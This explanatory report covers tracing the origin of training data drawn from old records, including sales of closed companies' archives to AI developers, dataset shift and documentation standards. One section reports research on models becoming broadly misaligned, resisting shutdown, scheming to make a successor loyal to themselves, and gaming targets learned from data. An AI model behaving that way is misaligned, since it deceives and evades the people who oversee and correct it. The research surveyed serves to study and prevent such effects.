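# Tracing the provenance of training data drawn from old and undocumented systems

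## What does it mean to trace the provenance of old data?

The provenance of a body of data is its origin and everything that has happened to it since. Tracing it means finding out who made the data, with what tools and for what purpose, who has held it, and what those people changed or threw away. Archivists have long done this for letters, ledgers and government files, and developers of artificial intelligence now have to do it for training data, the examples from which an AI model learns. Some of those examples come from records that other people made years ago for their own reasons. One source is old printed books, which companies buy in lots of a thousand to a million, as Toohey reported in *AI companies are buying up old books* (2026). Others are label sets that researchers compiled long ago and, most recently, the internal files of companies that have shut down.

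### The trade in closed companies' archives

A startup that closes leaves behind years of email, chat, work tickets and code. SimpleClosure, which handles the paperwork of closing companies, opened a marketplace for this material in April 2026. It had already processed nearly 100 sales over the previous year, at $10,000 to $100,000 per company, according to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, which draws on reporting by Forbes. By October it had processed more than 150, and 47 per cent of its deals included code or data, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). The buyers include AI developers such as Google, builders of training environments such as Surge AI, and suppliers of training data such as Mercor and Turing. In December 2025 Turing announced Project Lazarus, a programme to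 buy the complete code, design documents and internal wikis of defunct startups, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026).

Prices vary, and most of the figures are second-hand. The transcription company cielo24 received "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for 13 years of chat, email, tickets and shared files, according to the Forbes extract in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*. Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto startup, got about $25,000 for the code and expected perhaps $15,000 more for the workspace data. Landymore gives a total of over $1 million for SimpleClosure's first hundred or so sales in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*. If the true total is close to that, the average seller got little more than $10,000 and cielo24 was a rare exception.

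Offers run higher. According to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of Warmly, an AI startup, eight days after Warmly announced its sale to a larger software company. The founder refused. Brokers named fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million in pitches, not completed sales, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026).

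Buyers want these archives mainly for training agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in many steps, using software as an employee would. Developers build simulated workplaces, called reinforcement learning gyms, where an agent attempts a task and receives a reward if the result is good. They fill these workplaces with material from real archives. In an example from 财联社, a support ticket records that an employee cannot log in, engineers discuss the cause in chat, an email gives the solution, and the code archive holds the change that fixed the fault. Together, these records show how the fault was diagnosed and fixed. Newsroom America noted that no company has released a test comparing such material with invented offices, so it is still unclear whether agents learn more from real archives.

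The largest publicly known sale was of internal data from Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the bankruptcy auction for the data in August with a bid of $10 million, ahead of Mercor's $7.5 million (Bomey, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*, 2026). A judge approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, 2026).

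The sale went through a court, so the paperwork is public and gives a good idea of what the buyer of such an archive learns about it. The inventory, which PPC Land (2026) reviewed, lists the source software system, a count and a start date for most groups of records. The emails came from 80,000 accounts and began in 2018. There were 667,563 IT support tickets. The code came with 372,585 commits (saved changes), each with an author and a time. The contract also required that removing personal details preserve "referential integrity", which means that a ticket and an email about the same person must still point to the same, now nameless, person.

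Google had few other assurances. Spirit sold the archive "as is" under the August contract and did not warrant that its disclosures were accurate or complete. The inventory, as PPC Land describes it, lists holdings but not the instructions staff followed when they wrote, how long each system kept old messages, or what people deleted before the airline failed.

Even the size of the archive is uncertain. The August inventory listed 100 million emails, a suspiciously round number given that it counted exactly 17,082,644 items in one file store. SmarterArticles reported that a November court filing put the emails at about 1.9 billion, with no explanation for the difference. Perhaps the August figure was a guess, the later count included every copy of a message in every mailbox, or the date range grew. A developer would want to know which, because an email that appears in forty mailboxes may have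 forty times the weight in training.

One advantage of buying a small startup's archive is that the founder is still there to answer questions. Sunset, a rival of SimpleClosure, bases its valuations partly on how the startup's team used its tools, according to SmarterArticles, so at least one seller already asks about working habits. However, nobody has published what a buyer receives in writing.

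### The basic terms

A support ticket from Spirit is a *legacy record*, which is a record that an earlier system or organisation made for its own purposes and that someone later reuses as data. The person who opened the ticket was trying to log in and wasn't thinking about training a model.

The *collection conditions* of a record are who made it, with what tools and instructions, for what purpose, and what they kept or discarded. For the ticket, they would include the form the employee had to fill in, any target the support desk had for closing tickets quickly, and any rule for purging old ones. Provenance includes these conditions and the record's later history, which for the ticket covers the export from the ticket system, the removal of names, the sale, and any filtering the developer did before training.

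*Metadata* is data about a record, such as the time someone opened the ticket. It often survives when records of the collection conditions do not, because software writes it automatically, while someone has to decide to write down conditions such as an office rule.

*Alignment-relevant training data* is training data that affects a model's values, preferences or conduct. For example, a developer might reuse a moderator's decision to remove a forum post to teach a model what is unacceptable. The term also covers preference labels (a person's choice of the better of two answers), demonstrations of how to do a task, and texts about how people or AI systems behave. Much of an office archive qualifies. For instance, a thread in which a manager decides whether to tell a customer about a mistake is a demonstration of conduct.

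### How knowledge of origin is lost

People lose track of where records came from in four main ways: the records' creators leave, the table that explains the codes goes missing, someone moves the records to a new system, or someone keeps some records and deletes others without documenting it.

People keep much of the context for their records in their heads. They know which channel was for jokes, which manager demanded a written trail, and which form everyone filled in carelessly. While a company is operating, a newcomer can ask them. When it closes, everyone leaves at once, and the further back the records go, the fewer of the people who wrote them anyone could still find. Spirit's personnel records, for example, cover 175,658 employees and go back to August 1986.

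Codes lose their meaning more abruptly, because older systems saved space by storing a short code in place of a description and kept the meanings in a separate table or a printed manual. Suppose a ticket archive has a field for the reason a ticket was closed, with values from 1 to 9, and the table is gone. An analyst can still count the sevens, and may guess from the text of the tickets that 7 means "user error". But if the support desk reused the number, the guess could be right for 2015 and wrong for 2019. Buyers of commercial records still face this problem; Spirit's inventory, for example, includes 3.5 billion observations of fare basis codes, short strings that airlines compose partly by their own conventions.

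Moving records to a new system can lose information even when every record arrives. An export to a plain table keeps the values but may drop the on-screen labels, the old software's rules about which entries were allowed, and the edit history. Google seems to have been aware of this when it set its delivery terms. It asked for the email to stay in its native Microsoft environment during the transfer and for the code to arrive with its full history, but it allowed data from systems such as payroll to be exported as plain tables or database dumps.

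Earlier moves are harder to see. Spirit's revenue records begin in May 2008, but its records of flights flown begin in April 2023 and its base fare records in July 2025. The airline was flying and charging fares before those later dates. Spirit may have kept the older records in a system it later replaced, or deleted them under a retention rule, but the start dates alone don't show which.

Removing personal details is another such change. Constantin (2026) found in *Spirit Airlines data* that the August contract let Google choose the firm that did this work, pay for it and comment on the process. Anyone who later wants to know whether an odd phrase was an employee's own or came from the cleaning will need that firm's notes.

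Selection does the least visible damage, because the remaining data doesn't show what was removed. Spirit's case is again unusually well documented. The inventory marks as excluded some 30.9 million call recordings, 15.8 million customer chat sessions and 2.5 million requests for disability assistance, along with passengers' complaints to the Department of Transportation. Smalley reported that Google agreed in November to leave out employees' safety and disciplinary records as well. There were good privacy reasons for these exclusions, but they mean that a model will be trained on records of the airline's staff at work with most of the complaints about them removed. A developer who has the court papers can allow for that, but a private sale leaves no such papers, and a founder who deletes an embarrassing channel before the export may tell nobody.

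Selection also affects the market as a whole. The median business-software company in SimpleClosure's closure data was founded in 2022 and lasted 3.78 years. Archives that reach buyers by this route therefore come disproportionately from young firms that failed, and Landymore asks whether those firms' practices are the best preparation for an AI that is supposed to succeed in business.

### Dataset shift

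The statistical harm from all this has a name. *Dataset shift* is a difference between the data from which a model learned and the data on which people use it, or between one part of a training set and another. Write *x* for the input (here, the text of a ticket) and *y* for the label (here, whether staff marked it urgent). Three forms are usual:

- The inputs change. The mix of tickets, P(*x*), is different, but staff treat any given kind of ticket as before, so P(*y* given *x*) stays the same. This is covariate shift.
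- The mix of labels changes. Urgent tickets become more or less common, so P(*y*) is different, but urgent tickets look as they always did, and so do routine ones: P(*x* given *y*) stays the same. This is label shift.
- The relation between inputs and labels changes. The same ticket now gets a different label, so P(*y* given *x*) is different. This is concept shift.

An invented company receives 1,000 tickets a year, all about either logins or billing. The table shows its first year and three versions of its second.

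| | Login tickets (urgent) | Billing tickets (urgent) | All urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 500 (200, or 40%) | 500 (50, or 10%) | 250 |
| Second year, inputs change | 800 (320, or 40%) | 200 (20, or 10%) | 340 |
| Second year, label mix changes | 600 (400, or 67%) | 400 (100, or 25%) | 500 |
| Second year, relation changes | 500 (50, or 10%) | 500 (200, or 40%) | 250 |

In the version where the inputs change, the company has had more login trouble. In the version where the label mix changes, a bad software release has doubled the number of real emergencies. Four in five of them concern logins, as in the first year. In the last version, a new manager has told staff to put billing first.

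That last case is the worst for a user of old data. The yearly totals match those of the first year, with 500 tickets of each kind and 250 urgent tickets in all, so a quick check would find nothing wrong. But when both years are pooled, 25 per cent of login tickets and 25 per cent of billing tickets are urgent. A model trained on the pooled data will therefore learn that a ticket's subject has no bearing on its urgency, which was true in neither year.

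We also can't always identify the cause from the numbers. The figures for the bad software release would look the same if login tickets had become more common and staff had also become more willing to label tickets urgent. To distinguish the two explanations, someone needs the manager's memo or a colleague who remembers what happened. A change like this in how people produced, selected or coded the data is an *undocumented shift* if no surviving document records it.

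### Three questions under one word

People who ask about the provenance of training data may want to know whether a developer is allowed to use it, whether it is authentic, or what it is evidence of. These questions are answered from different sources, and answering one well may not answer the others.

The argument over Spirit has mostly been about permission. In a letter to the heads of Google and Spirit, 121 members of Congress warned that removing names does not necessarily make a dataset anonymous (Smalley, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*, 2026). The flight attendants' union also objected, but dropped its objection after Google accepted an independent review of the cleaned data. The judge then found that the procedures for removing personal details complied with data protection law. None of this concerns whether the archive is complete or what its messages mean.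 The same distinction appears in the August contract, in which Spirit warranted that it owned the data and had authority to sell it, but disclaimed accuracy and completeness.

Archivists call data authentic if it is what it is said to be and no one has tampered with it. Emails attributed to Spirit's staff, for example, are authentic if the staff sent them in their present form. Archivists distinguish authenticity from reliability, which is whether the content can be trusted as a statement of fact.

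The same data can be evidence of different things, depending on the conditions under which it was collected. Suppose a support desk closed half its tickets within four minutes. If staff closed each ticket when the fault was fixed, the archive is evidence of quick repairs. If they met a five-minute target by closing unresolved tickets and reopening the same faults under new numbers, it is evidence of staff gaming the target, and an agent that learns from it may learn to do the same. Every ticket could be authentic in either case. This report covers both whether old data is authentic and what it is evidence of. It discusses the law only where it requires developers to disclose where their data came from.

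## Why does the origin of training data matter for how a model behaves?

Models often carry what they learn from one subject into others, so an agent that learned to game a target from old support tickets may also game targets in unrelated work. What a model carries over can also depend on facts that the text doesn't show, such as why someone wrote it or which AI model produced it. A developer could therefore read a dataset, find nothing wrong, and still be surprised by the model's behavior. There is strong evidence that behavior spreads from one subject to another, but weaker and mostly indirect evidence that better records of origin would help.

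### Conduct changes outside the subject of the data

Much of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a small set of examples. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. They prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced sets of answers, all in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. They checked that the answers were factually defensible, and all the sets passed OpenAI's moderation screening.

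The researchers then asked about subjects absent from the training data, such as criminal justice and the environment, and an AI judge scored the political lean of each reply from 0 to 1. The right-leaning answers had moved the model 0.19 to the right on average, and the left-leaning ones 0.17 to the left. Three other AI judges gave almost the same pattern. Even the balanced answers moved the model somewhat to the right, so a developer can't assume balanced data will have no effect. Fifty answers in the style of a human-resources consultant, the sort of text a company archive might hold, moved it 0.15 to the left.

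Some of this may reflect a simple association between words, because the models also changed how often they chose to turn left or right at a fork in the road. The effect was weaker in Google's open model Gemma 3, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Graham and colleagues, who presented the work at a 2026 workshop of the ICML machine learning conference, don't know the mechanism but suspect that the model takes on a persona that fits the answers. If so, the model is in effect inferring who wrote its training data and could be wrong about that.

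*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) looked at pretraining, the long first stage of training, before fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. It compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on roughly 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). The training texts differed mainly in what they contained about AI.

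The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning here that it served an AI's own ends against the wishes of the people responsible for it. In one scenario, the AI could secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

| Text about AI in the training data | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
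|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| As found, plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| As found, plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text. AI models wrote them around the situations in the article questions, so a good score on those questions could come from having seen similar situations in training. But the researchers wrote no documents for the textbook questions, and the improvement there was almost as large. The harm from bad examples didn't carry over to the textbook questions in the same way. The first two rows suggest that ordinary web text about AI does some damage. However, the filter flagged 9 per cent of the pretraining data, including neutral discussion, so something else in that material may explain part of the gap.

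### What the text leaves out

The best evidence that context matters comes from work on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example leads to broad misconduct. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned models on conversations in which an assistant responded to coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

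The researchers also ran a control in which they kept the insecure code and changed only the request, so that the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version didn't become broadly misaligned.

This matters a lot for old data, because an archive can easily keep an answer without the request that prompted it. Suppose a company's code archive contains a login page with an obvious security hole, and a ticket records that the security team ordered the page for a staff exercise. A buyer who gets the code without the ticket has the harmful version of the dataset, even though every line of code is authentic.

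One explanation for why a stated purpose helps is that the model doesn't need to assume bad intentions to make sense of the answer. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers a related explanation, that the request ties the behaviour to a particular situation, so the behaviour appears less often elsewhere. In support of this, models trained on the version with a stated purpose still write insecure code about as often as the others.

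The protection is incomplete, however. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and found that misaligned replies to the standard test questions were close to zero. When they added a note about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, the rate rose to 7.1 per cent. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both conditions. The rate for GPT-4o with the note was only 0.3 per cent, so the size of the effect also varies by model.

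The writer of a text may matter as well as its purpose, at least when the writer is another AI model. In experiments on *subliminal learning*, a researcher tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and has it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter keeps only well-formed numbers. A second model, the student, trains on 10,000 of these sequences and then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although no example mentioned one. Nobody could find that preference by reading the numbers, but a record of which model wrote them, and under what instructions, would at least give a reason to look for it.

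Company archives probably contain a lot of model-written text, because many of the closed firms were founded only shortly before ChatGPT's release. Staff rarely note which of their messages a chatbot drafted.

How much they should worry about it is in dispute. In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect comes from one method of fine-tuning. LoRA saves computation by leaving a model's original table of weights, *W*₀, untouched and learning a compact correction to it:

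*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *B* and *A* are two thin tables of numbers, *α* sets the strength of the correction, and *r*, the rank, limits how complex the correction can be. Nief and colleagues varied the rank while trying to pass on a preference for wolves. The student, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of replies before training. After training, it did so in 1.0 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When they trained all the weights directly, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. At rank 32, testing the student without the system prompt used in training cut the figure from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent.

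So subliminal learning is fragile, and a developer who trains all of a model's weights may face little risk from it. But LoRA is widely used, and the original experiments also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes those models, so it's unclear whether the critique applies to those results.

### What careful readers miss

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts can foresee side effects by reading the data. Their automated search found 6,575 sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers, each of which causes some unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or excusing drunk driving. Twenty-one machine learning researchers then each read eight sets and, for each set, picked from a list of eight behaviours the one they thought it would cause.

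They were right 63 per cent of the time, but a random guess would have been right half the time because many sets caused several of the behaviours. When only the intended behaviour counted, they were right 21 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for chance. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better, scoring 86 per cent on the first measure and 57 per cent on the second. Most of the difference came from answering "resisting shutdown", which was true of two-thirds of the sets.

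The test was harsh because the search favoured sets whose effects were hard to predict. The side effects were often modest, and some did not reappear when the training was repeated. The researchers used LoRA throughout, so the doubts about that method may apply here. Most of the sets also affected five other models, but only 53 per cent of the hardest to predict did. Experts would presumably do better with data that nobody had designed to fool them. Even so, reading a sample and finding it harmless is weak evidence that it is harmless.

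As a supplementary check that takes little compute, Graham and colleagues put five training examples into the original model's prompt and compared its replies with those of the fine-tuned model. The examples tended to shift the replies in the same direction as fine-tuning did, but by much less. On some subjects they had no effect, even though fine-tuning produced a substantial shift.

Good records can help a developer trace a fault in a released model, but they don't guarantee that the developer will foresee it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, training the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic presumably knew where its own training material came from and still didn't predict this. It was able to connect the misconduct to that part of the training, which it then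 left out of Opus 4.8. The new model no longer showed the same misconduct in a simulated business, but it fell for scams more easily and made less money.

### Dilution and later training

All these experiments may seem far from how developers train large models. An office archive would be a small part of a huge mixture, and a developer would normally train the model further in good conduct afterward. Both objections have some support.

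A model fine-tuned on one narrow subject carries traces of it in its internal activity, even while it processes unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removes those traces, and notes that narrow fine-tuning may be a poor stand-in for broader training. Graham and colleagues tried a similar remedy by adding an equal amount of general assistant data to their economics answers. The right-leaning model then differed significantly from the original in only 2 of 10 subject areas, but the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed in all 10.

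Dilution can also hide a problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20 per cent insecure code, the model gave misaligned replies to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. With a system prompt requiring answers formatted as Python code, the rate was 22.3 per cent. In another experiment they used recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned replies to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its replies to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

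The best practical argument for recording provenance seems to be that it helps testers choose prompts. They can't try every possible prompt, but if they know that the training mixture contains flawed code or recipes from a doubtful source, they can focus on prompts related to that material.

The amount of data matters too. The documents that Tice and colleagues added made up 1 per cent of the mixture, but that was more than five billion tokens, all about the conduct under test. A small startup's archive will probably be much smaller, and most of it will be about something else, so one such archive is unlikely to move a pretrained model from 45 per cent to 9.

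The stronger objection is that later training could override the effects of pretraining data. After pretraining, developers use *post-training* to teach a model to follow instructions and behave well. Tice and colleagues gave their four models identical post-training, then tested them with a system prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest conduct. The model that had seen extra good examples still benefited from them, choosing the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one with unaltered web text. The harm from extra bad examples did not persist, and the model that had seen them also ended up better than the one with unaltered web text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier to train away. The good examples gave no protection against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning.

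Dubiński and colleagues found something similar when they corrected a GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code. After 10,000 examples of good conduct, it gave misaligned replies in only 0.4 per cent of cases, even with the coding prompt, which most developers would call a success.

However, developers want company archives mainly for reinforcement learning gyms. Training in a gym is part of post-training, so there may be little training left to correct what an agent learns there. Anthropic's business training seems to have happened at this late stage, and its effects reached the released model.

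### Dated text as evidence of changing values

Developers who train a model on old books need to know the books' dates, because a model can evidently pick up a period from small signs, whether or not its developer wants it to. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training on outdated bird names led a model to behave as if it were living in the 19th century.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) deliberately use the age of training text to shape a model's values. They worry that models trained on today's preferences will entrench today's moral mistakes, and they hope to train models on how values have changed. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, sorted it by century, and trained a smaller and a larger model on each of the nine centuries. They then asked each model moral questions and summarised its answers as a position on 19 scales, such as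 how strongly it favours one moral rule over another. They treat the changes in position from century to century as evidence of moral change. In one of their tasks, an algorithm is given part of this sequence and has to predict what comes next.

A text's recorded date determines which century's model learns from it, so the results depend on accurate dates. In a hypothetical example, 80 per cent of 18th-century texts approve of a practice, falling to 40 per cent in the 19th century and 5 per cent in the 20th. Approval drops by 40 points and then by 35. If one in five texts filed under the 19th century is really a reprint from the 18th, the 19th-century figure becomes 48 per cent (four-fifths of 40 plus one-fifth of 80), and approval appears to drop by 32 points and then by 43. The misdated texts make a slowing decline look as if it is speeding up, so an algorithm that extrapolates from these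 figures will get the pace of moral change wrong.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that historical texts are often mislabeled, and they filtered their data several times. Small dating errors shouldn't affect their results much, since each step is a century long. An error of a few years could matter more in newer data such as toxicity labels, where raters' standards may change quickly.

Correct dates wouldn't be enough, though. Qiu and colleagues found that religious content peaks in the 16th century and drops sharply after the 17th, which they link to the Reformation and the Enlightenment. But by their document counts, about two-thirds of the text comes from one collection of legal documents. If most of those are modern, as seems likely, part of the drop may reflect a change from books to court papers. To separate that effect from the historical change, a user would also have to know how the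 sources for each century were chosen.

### Telling the model where a text came from

A developer can also include provenance in the training text by placing a line about the source before each document, which is called *metadata conditioning*. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) uses the name of the website as this line for the first 90 per cent of pretraining, then omits it for the last 10 per cent so that the model also learns to work without it.

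The right kind of label makes training more efficient. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model that saw each document's full web address matched an ordinary model's test results after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Labels for quality and topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that labels helped only when they were detailed, and that combining two helpful kinds brought no further gain. By analogy, the label "email from a closed company" may be too coarse to help a model much, while a label giving the company, department and year might help.

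Labels can also do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated artificial sentences from 32 related grammars and trained models with and without labels that identified the grammar. Even in the labelled training data, half of the sentences had no labels, and the main tests used none. Given the first five symbols of a sentence, the model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81 per cent of the time, while the model trained with full labels never did. With 25 symbols, the two were about equal. The model trained with labels had learned to rely on them and was poor at working out the grammar from a short extract. A model trained with provenance labels might have similar trouble with a short, unlabelled question from a user.

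These results are about skill, and conduct may be different. Researchers have tried tagging pretraining documents as good or bad and, more recently, marking some material with a "quarantine" token, which nearby cues can reactivate, as *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) comes closer to provenance. Its method labels training examples with a description of how someone evaluated them, so that the model can learn to treat weak feedback differently from strong feedback. How a rating was produced is one of the conditions under which the data was collected. The evidence is two deliberately small experiments, which the paper presents as a proof of concept.

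None of these experiments directly tests provenance documentation. A direct test might give two teams the same archive, provide only one team with a written history of it, and compare how their models behave. The insecure-code control comes closest, because the researchers kept the answers the same and changed only the stated purpose. But they put the purpose in the training text, where the model could learn from it. A document in a developer's files can affect a model's behavior only if someone reads it and changes the training or testing as a result. The researchers also invented the purpose, so a false account of where data came from might protect a model just as well as a true one, and a model's good behavior is no evidence that the account is correct.

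## What do dataset documentation proposals ask, and what can old data not answer?

Machine learning researchers have proposed several standard forms for describing a dataset. Most are written for people who made the data or can ask someone who did. The people who made a legacy dataset are often gone, and questions about how they collected the data are the hardest for anyone else to answer.

### Datasheets

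The best-known form is the *datasheet*, a structured document that answers set questions about how people made a dataset and how others should use it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. Their questions fall into seven groups:

- Motivation: why the makers created the dataset, who they were and who paid.
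- Composition: what each item is, how many there are, what is missing, and whether the data could identify anyone.
- Collection process: how the makers got the data.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what they did to the raw data, and whether they kept a raw copy.
- Uses: what people have done with the dataset and what they should avoid.
- Distribution: how and when it goes out, and under what licence.
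- Maintenance: who looks after it and what happens to old versions.

The collection questions cover most of the conditions under which a dataset was gathered. The maker explains whether each item was observed directly, reported by a person or inferred from other data. Separate questions cover when the items were collected and when they were created, since someone can download old news articles today. Others cover the tools, the cost, the sampling method, any ethics review, and who did the work and what they were paid. If the data concerns people, the maker also explains whether they knew about the collection, consented to it and could withdraw their consent, and whether anyone studied how it might affect them.

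The form has a question about who collected the data and one about labelling in general, but none specifically about the instructions labellers received. This omission matters for alignment-relevant data because a company could answer every question about an old set of moderation decisions without mentioning its rule book.

A good answer can show developers what a dataset leaves out. Gebru and colleagues wrote a sample datasheet for a set of film reviews that two Cornell researchers had compiled for work on sentiment. The researchers had turned star ratings into labels, counting four or more stars out of five as positive and two or fewer as negative. On a four-star scale, the cut-offs were three and one. They discarded everything in between, so a developer who reads the datasheet knows that a model trained on the set was given no lukewarm reviews.

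But the same datasheet lists the collection tools, the collectors, the collection period and the ethics review as "Unknown". Gebru and colleagues had picked this dataset largely because its makers had documented it well. Outsiders documenting the ticket archive of a closed company will presumably be able to answer fewer of the questions.

Gebru and colleagues also state that datasheets are not meant for tracking provenance or versions. A datasheet describes a dataset as it stands, and a new version should get a new datasheet. Someone who wants to know what happened between two versions needs another kind of record.

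### Statements, cards and machine-readable records

*Data statements*, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language data, concentrate on people. The person writing one explains why the dataset's makers chose the texts, what variety of the language the texts are in, who wrote or spoke them, and who labelled them. Knowing who the labellers were helps when a label depends on their background. For example, someone who doesn't speak a dialect may mark an ordinary phrase as rude.

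Google researchers developed *Data Cards*, which summarize datasets for a wide range of readers, including non-specialists. Vonderhaar, Procko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* that a card gives an overview of the whole dataset but not the history of a single item. They propose storing that history inside each image file. In their demonstration, the record for an AI-generated picture includes the model, the prompt and the random seed. It also names the picture "image_of_person", although the picture shows two dogs, so even a record stored inside the file needs checking.

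*Croissant* is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 fields in version 1.1. Ten hold basic facts such as the name, creator and licence. The other 20 belong to a "Responsible AI" extension, which covers topics including the collection method, the collection period, missing data and annotation. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets, can generate some of the basic fields from the files themselves, but most of the extension has to be filled in by someone who knows the answers.

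Even a simple field can be ambiguous. When several people checked the "publisher" field for the same datasets, they agreed no better than chance. Some took it to mean the site that hosts the data, others the conference that published the paper, and others the authors' employer.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, designed its *PROV* model for recording what happened to something over time. PROV has three basic parts. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file. An *activity* is something that happens over a period and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity. Suppose a contractor removes names from a closed company's support tickets. In slightly simplified PROV notation, the record could be:

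```
used(name_removal, ticket_export, -)
wasGeneratedBy(clean_tickets, name_removal, 2026-11-24)
wasAssociatedWith(name_removal, contractor, cleaning_rules)
wasDerivedFrom(clean_tickets, ticket_export)
```

The activity is the removal of names, which used the exported tickets and produced the clean ones. The agent is the contractor, who followed a plan, the cleaning rules. The dash means nobody gave a time for that event.

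A developer can follow a chain of such statements from a training file back to the original export. RDMkit's *How to document and track your data provenance?*, a guide for life scientists, includes the option of having software write them automatically as it processes data. This helps from the day a developer receives an archive, but it does little to document earlier events. If the company purged its old tickets in 2014 and nobody remembers, nobody will enter the purge as an activity, and the chain will look complete without it.

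### Who made the labels

Preference and safety labels need more detail about the people who gave them, because there is often no correct answer to check a rating against. In 2022, Mark Díaz and colleagues proposed *CrowdWorkSheets*, a set of questions for developers who pay people to label data. The questions cover how the developer worded the task and chose the annotators, what platform and terms the annotators worked under, and what the developer did when annotators disagreed.

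The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, shows how much a developer can keep. It links ratings of replies from 21 language models to the survey answers of the 1,500 raters, who came from 75 countries. A user can check, for instance, whether older and younger raters disagree about a subject. This isn't possible with an old label set that holds only the majority's choice, because the individual ratings are gone.

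Older datasets rarely have anything comparable. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes a standard for medical images, scored four well-known datasets on provenance, and they averaged 0.4 out of 5. Three had no provenance for individual annotations. The makers of the fourth, a set of lung scans, described their annotation protocol in a paper but withheld the identities of the doctors who read the scans. The scores are harsh, given that no standard required these details when researchers made the datasets.

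### Sorting the questions for a legacy dataset

In *retrospective documentation*, people who did not make a dataset document it after the fact. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote a datasheet of this kind for BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books that researchers in Toronto and at MIT had gathered from the website Smashwords. Google later used BookCorpus to train BERT, an influential early language model. Its makers had described the dataset in one short paragraph and six summary statistics.

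For each collection question, the table gives a rough guide to where an answer might come from for a legacy dataset, and the answer for BookCorpus. "Papers" includes contracts, manuals and web pages as well as research articles.

| Collection question | Likeliest source for old data | Answer for BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| How did the makers acquire each item? | Papers | Downloaded from Smashwords |
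| What tools did they use? | Papers | Scraping software, no longer available |
| How did they choose the sample? | Papers, with inspection as a check | Free books of at least 20,000 words |
| When did they collect it? | Inspection, as a range | Unknown, but before December 2015 |
| Did it come from the people concerned? | Papers or inspection | No, from a third party |
| Did those people know and agree? | Papers | Likely not told; did not consent |
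| Could they withdraw later? | Papers | Likely no |
| Did an ethics board review the work? | Papers, if the board kept them | Likely no |
| Did anyone study the effects on people? | Papers | Likely no |
| Who did the work, and for what pay? | Usually lost | Unknown |
| What did collection cost? | Usually lost | No entry |

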